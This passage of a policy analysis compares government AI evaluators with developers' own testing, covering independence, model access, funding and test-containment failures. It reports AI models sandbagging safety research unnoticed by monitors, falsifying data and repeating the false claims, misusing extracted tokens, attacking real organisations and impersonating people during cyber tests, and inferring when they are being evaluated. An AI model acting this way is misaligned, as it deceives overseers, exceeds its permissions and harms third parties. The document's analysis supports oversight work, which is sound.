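Apart from persuasion, all this work falls largely within areas that companies already test, and the companies sometimes found the problem first. In the month before AISI's August disclosure, which Axios covered in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked real organisations during tests. AISI modelled its simulations of Astra partly on those incidents.

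OpenAI later found a problem in an area where AISI had already looked. Before Astra's release, AISI placed the model in a simulated AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage and very few refusals to help. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI had caught Astra quietly underperforming on safety research tasks, and that the company's own monitors had mostly missed it. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since AISI was looking for sabotage and underperformance can be hard to tell from lack of ability. But OpenAI could watch Astra do real research for months, which no simulation before release could have matched.

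Developers also have far more data, which helps them find rare failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra taking the final turn in each. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. At Astra's rate of about one case per 1,600 tasks, an outside tester who ran 500 similar tasks would have only about a 27% chance of seeing one.

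Government testers have so far been better at devising difficult test situations than at identifying new risks. That is a good reason to let them design their own tests, but a weaker one to let them write every company's list of risk categories. Private testers can also devise such situations well. Apollo, a private organisation, had three days to test Astra and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, then sometimes repeated the false claims when a person asked about them.

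### A register of predictions

Recording predictions before each major release would provide better evidence. The developer, a government evaluator and a nonprofit such as METR could each deposit a dated list of the harms they had tested for and what they had found. A year later, an independent panel would compare the lists with the serious incidents that had happened.

A harm that only the government had listed would count in favour of government-chosen categories, and one that only the developer had listed would count against them. A harm listed by both the government and the nonprofit would support outside testing in general, but not a special role for the state. The panel would also have to count warnings about harms that never occurred, while allowing that safeguards may have prevented them.

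Such a register would work badly for persuasion, because people rarely know what changed their minds and so don't report it. Researchers would need field studies comparing opinions in places an AI campaign had reached with opinions in similar places it hadn't. If those studies found effects large enough to change elections, OpenAI would have to defend excluding persuasion by arguing that a changed election is not severe enough to count.

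The disagreement over Astra's conduct would be quicker to investigate. AISI and OpenAI could run both sets of tests on several new models whose developers had seen neither set. If models that did well on OpenAI's tests kept failing AISI's, OpenAI's tests would be missing something important about how models behave. If the models mostly scored similarly on both, Astra's supply-chain attacks would look more like a weakness of one model.

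## How independent is a government evaluator?

Comparing AISI's tests with OpenAI's is useful only if AISI can publish results that OpenAI or the British government dislikes. A government evaluator can come under pressure from the company whose model it tests, from the ministers it works for, and from people who want their own country's AI industry to win. Its independence from companies and ministers depends in practice on whether they can stop an evaluation, change its scope or block publication. Pressure to help the domestic industry rarely comes as an order, so independence from it has to be judged by whether the evaluator chooses, designs and publishes tests of foreign and domestic models in the same way.

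### Pressure from the companies

A developer can prevent a test before release by withholding the model. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and the agreements that the American centre, CAISI, signs with developers are also voluntary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Under these agreements, the centre can test models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. In return, developers get information they can use to improve their models. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

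The announcement doesn't say whether a company may review or veto a report, as OpenAI could with METR's report on GPT-5. It does show that the government can change the terms of its agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made their first agreements with the centre in 2024. The centre later renegotiated both to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

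Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has several kinds of ties to the companies whose models it examines. It advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, and it has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The memorandum covers collaboration rather than the testing of a particular product, so AISI's staff may be working with the same company whose models they examine.

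Ministers also want things from developers. In February 2025, the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both AISI's new name and a partnership with Anthropic. The partners planned to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and Anthropic's chief executive hoped Claude could help government agencies. A separate government unit arranged the deal, so AISI wasn't bargaining with a company while testing its model. But a minister who is counting on Claude has a reason to hope AISI finds nothing alarming.

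AISI's published work gives little sign that it softens its findings to stay on good terms with companies. It reported that Astra attacked outside software projects, that all five models it checked for cheating had cheated, and that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, developers' own safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable also list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

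The same documents list none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether that is because the American centre was gentler with the companies, had too few staff to find much, or reported its findings in secret.

Goodwill may have more influence over when an evaluator publishes. AISI published its full report on Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after OpenAI had described them. AISI had unfinished experiments, which is a good reason to wait, but the delay let OpenAI give the first account of a finding against its own product.

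Softening is hardest to detect when the evaluator leaves out a test altogether. One way to look for it would be to compare AISI's work on closed models with its work on open-weight models, which it can download without permission. If AISI tested the open models for more kinds of harm, or drew harsher conclusions from similar scores, dependence on companies would be a likely explanation. The Astra reports suggest the opposite, since they are among the most critical AISI has published.

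### How ministers moved the categories

Governments have renamed the two institutes three times since the start of 2025. The Trump administration also gave the American centre a new subject in its AI Action Plan.

| Date | Change | Added or stressed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute | Criminal misuse team; leading role in testing both open and closed models | Bias and freedom of speech |
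| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | "Demonstrable" risks; rivals' systems; resisting foreign regulation | No risk named |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models | No risk named |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Nothing | Nothing |

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at a security conference in Munich and insisted that AISI's work "won't change". He was partly right. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published nine months earlier, listed its main tests as cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, which all fit easily under "security". But AISI's founding list had included biased outputs, and its experiment on career advice for richer and poorer teenagers would probably fall outside the new focus.

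Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, saying that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. His example, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, which is different from testing frontier models for them. Citing an international scientific report, he kept the risk that a model might become dangerous without human direction in AISI's remit. AISI also later published its persuasion study in *Science*, so in practice the change narrowed its work less than the press release suggested.

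The letter also shows that the minister controls AISI's scope. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. AISI is a directorate of his former ministry, and he changed its focus by announcement. Parliament did not vote on the change, though he did give it his reasons.

AISI is also close to the rest of the government. Transformer reports that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. These connections help AISI get the government's attention. They may also make its staff more likely to see AI risk as a matter for the security services and less likely to study harms such as discrimination.

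Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the first renaming as a break with the past. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He did not name any test that the centre would stop running.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The new remit gives some support to both views. The centre kept its evaluations for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons, which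 Carson could fairly call the core mission, but it also gained the conflicting duty of resisting foreign regulation.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then directed the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party narratives. It also recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. That framework is general guidance for organisations that use AI, not a list of what the centre tests, but the recommendation shows how directly an administration can change which risks a standards agency names.

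The latest renaming had the least effect. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, President Trump promised to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and backed self-regulation by the industry. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST now lists the same six tasks for the centre as Lutnick did in 2025, in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

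### What the White House has stopped

The White House has affected the American centre far more by controlling its staff and publications than by any change of name.

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as director after four days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

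Officials also deleted the May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within days. A source told Axios that staff received no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Gold later reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. Gold's sources also said that the centre then had to stop communicating with the public and could not attend meetings with other agencies.

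In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The centre was still expected to test models and share its findings inside the government.

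Security concerns can justify withholding some findings, and the order to pause came amid worries that criminals might use models such as Mythos. But security concerns don't explain why officials deleted a page listing the companies that had agreed to testing.

The pause was also selective. The centre later released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3. The Action Plan had directed the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate", and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking still gave a censorship score for each of four languages. Its latest reports contain no such results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain the omission and to say whether the centre would run such tests in future. A presidential plan had added a risk category to the centre's work, and a year later the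 category was gone from its reports with no public explanation, whereas OpenAI published a change log when it dropped persuasion.

The White House has since become more closely involved in the centre's daily work. In October, the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). However, NIST opened its consultation on measuring uplift later that month.

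The White House can therefore block publication and replace the people who decide what to test. It is unclear whether the White House has ever stopped a test of a particular model. Transformer's sources said over the summer that testing was continuing as before. No British minister is known to have suppressed an AISI report, but because AISI sits inside a ministry, it would have little formal protection if one tried.

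Another country's government can interfere too. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI lost its early access for 17 days.

### Testing a rival's models

The American centre has to assess the "state of international AI competition" as well as the dangers of models. Its reports on Chinese models do both, because a finding that a Chinese model is insecure is a warning to users and helps American companies sell their own models.

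In June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and for research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models that helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". A Chinese developer could quote his letter as evidence that CAISI's reports are partly marketing for American competitors.

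The centre's best defence is that other people can check much of its work. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking gives scores on each benchmark and refers readers to a published description of the method. Anyone can download these open-weight models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. The results also include some favourable findings, such as GLM-5.2's strong science score.

Published data can reveal a wrong score, but not bias in which models an evaluator chooses to report on. Suppose an evaluator accurately tests ten foreign and ten domestic models, finds serious flaws in half of each group, and publishes only the foreign reports. Every number would be correct, but readers would conclude that foreign models were more dangerous. Since the June order, the centre's published assessments have looked more like this one-sided selection. Its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes American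 models mainly for comparison. Outsiders also can't repeat some of the centre's tests, such as its programming benchmark, because they are private.

Working with another country's institute makes an evaluator a little more independent. Britain's AISI took part in testing Kimi K3, and Britain has no leading frontier developer to protect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. But Britain is a close American ally and depends on American companies for access, so a Chinese developer might not regard AISI as neutral.

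Britain also has commercial interests. The government presented AISI's 2025 relaunch as a way to boost public confidence in AI and increase its use, which it expected to help the economy grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further and propose that AISI help British companies that test and certify AI, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI's skills would be useful in that role, but taking it on would give AISI a reason to favour British testing firms and the kinds of test they sell. A different public body could promote the industry instead.

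### A different conflict of interest from a developer's

A developer's commercial bias is easy to predict no matter who runs the company, so readers know to be more sceptical of reassuring results than of alarming ones.

Political bias can make a government evaluator too harsh or too lenient. An administration that dislikes Anthropic might want a harsh report on Claude, while one that wants to beat China might not want any American model criticized. Readers would have to work out which pressure applied when a report was written. A change of government could also reverse the bias, so this year's results might not be comparable with last year's.

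Developers now have some duties that government evaluators lack. California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but CAISI had no similar duty when it dropped the censorship results.

These limits do not make a company a better judge of its own products. AISI has been willing to embarrass the companies it depends on. It is less independent of ministers, who have so far used their power over it fairly openly. The American centre is a weaker check, because the White House has controlled what it publishes and intervened in who leads it. How far to trust a government evaluator therefore depends on which one it is.

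Politicians and campaigners often claim to know what the public thinks about this. Kyle wrote that AISI's new focus matched "public expectations", but cited no survey. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Trump administration's gutting of agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. This addresses whether the administration deserves trust but doesn't measure how many people trust it.

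A survey that only asked people whether they trusted companies or the government would not help much. A useful survey would need to describe particular bodies and ask separately whether their staff can run a good test and whether they would be allowed to publish a bad result. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second about the American centre.

### Safeguards that would help

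The most common proposal is to give the evaluator a legal basis. A bill before the US House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do this for the American centre and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argues that a legal basis would help protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

A legal basis can also make an existing conflict permanent. If Congress copied the centre's current tasks into a statute, the law would require a testing body to keep resisting foreign regulation. It would be better to give that task to trade officials. A law that only established the centre would not have prevented the June order either, because an administration can keep an office open and tell it to stay silent.

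The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes more specific protections. Its proposal would authorise a larger version of the centre for five years, with its own line in a multi-year budget, so that an administration could not easily cut the centre's funding after an unwelcome finding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the centre after three years. The National Academies would separately study whether its science was sound, and the centre would report to Congress every year.

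The same proposal would make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. This would help a serious warning reach the president quickly, but an adviser who needs the president's confidence may hesitate to contradict the president in public. Congress could reduce that problem by having one official advise the president and another decide what to publish.

The June order is the strongest argument for a duty to publish, which could require a short report on every completed evaluation within, say, 60 days of the model's release. The report would name the version tested, the risk categories covered, the time allowed and the main conclusion. Officials could remove details that would help an attacker, but they would have to disclose the removal, and someone outside the evaluator's chain of command would check the reason. The duty would have to cover American and Chinese models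 equally. It could also require the evaluator to announce when it drops a category and why.

A developer that now accepts private criticism might refuse to share its models if the evaluator had to publish what it found. A duty to publish would therefore work best alongside a legal right to test. Without that right, the evaluator could at least publish a list of the models it requested and the companies that refused.

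## Can governments get the access, staff and secure facilities they need?

A legal right to test would give an evaluator access to the model, but a good test also takes time, computing power, skilled people and a safe place to run it. For several weeks in autumn 2026, AISI reportedly could not test some new American models before their release. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months that year, after AI agents acted against real people. The American centre, CAISI, has agreements with five leading developers, but critics consider it underfunded.

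### What a good test requires

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the tester did not give it a fair chance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Most shortages of access, staff or secure facilities push the score further below the model's real ability, though some can push it up.

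| What the tester lacks | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Time before release | Staff run only the automated tests and can't follow up odd results | Too low |
| A version with safeguards off | Refusals count as failures | Too low |
| Sight of the model's reasoning | Cheating or deliberate underperformance is harder to notice | Either way |
| Computing power | The model has to stop before it finishes | Too low |
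| Staff who can get the model's best performance | Poor tools and prompts hold the model back | Too low |
| Information about the training data | The model may remember answers instead of working them out | Too high |

Being unable to test a model with its safeguards off probably distorts a capability score more than any other gap in access. Under its standard restrictions, Astra almost never built the demonstration exploits that it usually built for approved defenders. A tester with an ordinary account would have learned what customers can get from the model but very little about what it can do.

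Governments need more access time as tests get longer. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, took 42.6 hours. AISI had four days to test the faster GPT-6.2 Astra. At the older model's speed, each copy of the range could have hosted only two consecutive runs in that time. AISI can run several copies at once, but a fault discovered on the third day would leave no time for another full run.

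In July 2026, AISI warned that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models if they rely on tests that use less computing, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). When AISI raised the usual caps on computing, models solved harder tasks, and its estimate of how fast the best models were improving changed. A government that limits computing in its tests could therefore misjudge both how dangerous models are and how long it has to prepare. AISI has since released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, so staff can use the saved computing for less certain results.

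Several small shortages can combine to produce a large error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would succeed in 60% of attempts on a cyber range under ideal conditions. The tester has too little computing power, a basic scaffold and a rushed schedule, and each cuts the score by a fifth. The measured result is 60% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 31%. If the capability threshold were 50%, the tester would report that a dangerous model was well below it.

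Outsiders are also more likely to overestimate a model whose training data included parts of the test. OpenAI was able to warn that Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws in ExploitBench. An outside tester who didn't know what was in that data might have accepted the model's perfect score as an accurate measure of its ability.

Access to a model's reasoning is useful but isn't enough to detect cheating, since GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often contained no sign of it. Testers also need the complete record of what the model did and enough time to read it. Europe's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't settle what that means, so a developer and a tester could easily disagree about any item in the table.

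### How AISI lost early access

Britain and the United States once planned to share access to models, and in April 2024 their AI safety institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

AISI's access still looked secure in mid-2026. On June 16, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A month later, Britain's science and technology department said in its annual report that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

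The public can't check how complete that access was. In January, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. In its written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), DSIT declined to give a running commentary on which models AISI was testing.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of early testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely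 with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's Astra before its release.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked these launches to reports that AISI would not get its usual early test. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

Politico explained why two days later. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House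 wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Anthropic never publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. But its announcement said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others. The government's wishes therefore probably influenced the decision.

The administration then changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give models to AISI before releasing them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

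Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is also the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. If the reports about earlier launches are right, AISI lacked access for longer. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the news that access had returned. In that time, developers released at least four important models that AISI reportedly had not tested in advance.

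AISI could still test the three public models afterwards, but by then customers already had access to any dangerous ability. It also needed the developers' help to switch off safeguards. Losing a few weeks of early access can therefore matter a lot, even if a government eventually tests every model.

The White House had a defensible reason for testing first. If a new model can find flaws in American power stations, officials will want time to fix them before more people get the model, including friendly governments. But both governments could have tested at the same time, instead of AISI having to wait until American officials had finished. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and American users benefit when developers fix them.

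### Would a legal power have helped?

AISI can't compel a company to share a model unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power. Such a law might have helped with Opus 5.5 if it had required developers to let AISI test a model before selling it to British customers. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have had to choose between following the White House's request and selling promptly in Britain.

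They might have released the models in Britain later. British businesses would then have fallen behind American ones, and ministers would have faced pressure to drop the requirement. The law would have done even less about Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain.

European officials have had similar trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes how ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1. This shows that a large market doesn't guarantee quick access to a model that a company sells only to selected American organisations. It doesn't show that the EU's legal power to obtain a model for evaluation fails, because the European Commission holds that power, not ENISA.

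A right to test would be most valuable in the country where the developers are based. The American centre doesn't have one either.

### The American agreements

Under the May 2026 agreements, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the American centre's voluntary testing. On the same day, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

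The American agreements seem to give the centre much of what a tester needs, including model versions with reduced safeguards and a route to classified testing. But its total of more than 40 evaluations is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were, since some may have taken weeks and others days. That total also isn't comparable with AISI's total of more than 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

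White House officials wanted more than that in May. The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a possible process in which companies would release models only after the models had "been proven safe", as with a new drug. Goldman (2026) observed in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that this resembled the oversight the administration had earlier criticised. The June executive order kept testing voluntary instead.

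Critics also doubted that external tests would be enough. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security nonprofit, told Goldman that the institute had found 23 security risks in the closed part of frontier models, where only the vendors could manage them. An evaluator that can only send prompts and read replies may see the effects of such a flaw without finding the cause. McGraw wanted regulators to open the models to scrutiny, which would require much more access than giving testers an unfiltered version.

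### Money and people

Congress has given the American centre little money by the standards of the industry it examines. In 2024, lawmakers announced up to $10 million to establish it, and in January 2026 they approved up to $10 million to expand it, along with $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. Goldman reports that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged the centre underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

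California's law treats a frontier developer as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, which is 50 times the centre's $10 million. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. At that rate, monitoring $50 million of computing would use up the centre's $10 million.

An evaluator doesn't have to match a developer's budget, though, because it doesn't train the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 at the median price of $168 per run. AISI and its partners spent five months building the range, and their labour almost certainly cost far more.

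Computing costs could still grow quickly if evaluators follow AISI's advice to raise their caps. A full-length run on The Last Ones, AISI's earlier cyber range, cost about $85 with Claude Opus. If every attempt at AISI's 96 shorter cyber tasks cost that much, ten attempts at each would come to about $82,000 per model. Testing 40 models that way for cyberattacks alone would cost $3.3 million, a third of the American centre's $10 million.

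AISI is better resourced, and Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 by the 2025–26 financial year. But the government has not always been open about its resources. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 how ministers would strengthen them, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026) described AISI's international partnerships and gave no figure for money or staff.

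A minister told Parliament in July that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The move could help AISI get money and attention, but it could also leave the institute more exposed to a prime minister who dislikes its findings.

Hiring is difficult for both institutes. In 2024, AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, seeking different arrangements for hiring AI specialists. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) calls these specialists some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields. In June 2026, AISI advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500 a year. That is high for the British public sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than private employers do.

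They also credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite this. Good researchers may accept lower pay in return for early access to many companies' models, which they couldn't get by working at one developer. The September dispute threatened this advantage too, because specialists have less reason to join AISI if it can't get the newest models.

In Washington, politics makes hiring harder. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left soon after President Trump took office and later joined Anthropic. Collin Burns reportedly lost the same job in April because he had worked at Anthropic. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for a developer. Officials have good reason to worry about conflicts of interest, but if they rule out all of these people, the centre will have few candidates who know how to get the best performance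 out of a model.

The European AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. It can also commission outside evaluations, so it doesn't have to employ every specialist itself. But outside experts come from the same small pool, and many may already work for the companies being evaluated.

Software can relieve part of the staff shortage. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and pick out what needs a closer look. This could save many hours of reading transcripts, but it can't replace the people who design tests and judge whether a strange result comes from a dangerous model or a broken test.

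### When AISI's own test went wrong

A tester that switches off a model's safeguards must itself contain the model, and in July 2026 AISI failed to do so. It had given agents internet access during a cyber test so that they could use the same tools as a human attacker. A few of the agents used that access to act against real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates this behaviour to July 25–28. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They found no resulting real-world harm.

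The quick response is less reassuring because the behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. It acknowledged that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Staff had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the task appeared impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But the misbehaviour also occurred in some correctly configured runs.

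The agents used an internet connection that AISI staff had opened for them, and none tried to break into AISI's other systems. This makes the problem easier to fix, but it also means that a strong sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) would not have prevented it.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around October 1. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access, and monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task as they happen. Staff also check that a model can solve each task by the intended route. The institute said it had support from the National Cyber Security Centre and described the work so far as a first phase.

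The pause overlapped with the access dispute, so even if AISI had received Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests for most of that month. A government with one main testing institute therefore has little backup capacity when something goes wrong there.

If the new controls stop a model from searching the internet and downloading tools, as real attackers can, it may score below its real ability. AISI wants network controls that let through only what a test needs. It could also use other AI models to imitate the outside world, as it did in its later tests of Astra. This is safer, but models sometimes notice that it is fake.

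It is also difficult to prevent a model from working out where it is running. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw ran in one of the institute's sandboxes. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can learn this much could behave better in government tests than it does with customers.

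### Companies had the same trouble

Developers and their contractors have not done noticeably better. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached the internet and other systems during cyber tests. In one, the made-up target had the same domain name as a real business, which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured outside test environment. Reuters reported that the company suspended external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by August 31 with new safeguards.

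OpenAI also described an incident involving its models at Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at Irregular also caused incidents at Meta and Anthropic. When several developers rely on the same contractor, its mistakes can affect them all, so private testing doesn't necessarily give them the backup that a single government institute lacks.

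*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three more such events in October, involving another testing company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data.

AISI's incident is therefore weak evidence that governments are worse than companies at running dangerous tests, and better evidence that everyone who runs them needs stronger controls. Governments may have an advantage in building those controls because they can draw on their own cyber agencies. The Australian government has already published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

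### How to tell whether the gap can close

Better access doesn't guarantee better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful now that leading companies have promised them access. AISI could answer part of that question by testing the same models twice.

AISI would first test each model before release, with whatever time and computing it had. After release, it would spend two months testing exactly the same version with a larger computing budget and a better scaffold. The developer would have to keep that version available with its safeguards off, and AISI would fix the scoring rules before the first test.

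If both tests put a model on the same side of a capability threshold, the short one was good enough for that decision. If only the longer test put it over the threshold, the short one had missed a danger because of the shortages. AISI could then repeat the longer test with one improvement removed at a time. This would show whether AISI most needed more days, more computing power or people with more skill, and ministers could fund that.

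AISI would need to do this for quite a few models. Even if the short test caught ten out of ten models over a threshold, it could still miss as many as one in four such models in the long run, because a test with a 26% miss rate has about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. A single miss would still be worth knowing about, because officials would otherwise have relied on the reassuring result.

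Funding and staffing are simpler to assess. The institutes could publish what they spend on evaluations, how many technical posts are vacant, and how many candidates reject their offers to work for a private employer. If AISI kept its specialists and filled its posts for several years at its current pay, the salary gap would matter less than critics fear.

The next model that Washington considers especially dangerous will be the best test of access. If AISI gets it before release with enough time to run its hardest tests, the October reversal will have made a difference. But a larger British budget won't secure that access if the White House again asks the developers to wait and they agree.

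## Do published government findings change policy and public understanding?

A government can get early access to a model, test it well, and still produce a finding that nobody acts on. The effects of published findings are hard to trace because developers also announce dangerous abilities and officials usually have several reasons for a policy. In the table, a link between a finding and an effect is documented if someone involved has connected the two, plausible if the timing and content fit, and unsupported if there is no good evidence for it.

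| Government finding | Possible effect | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI's advice on basic security | Documented |
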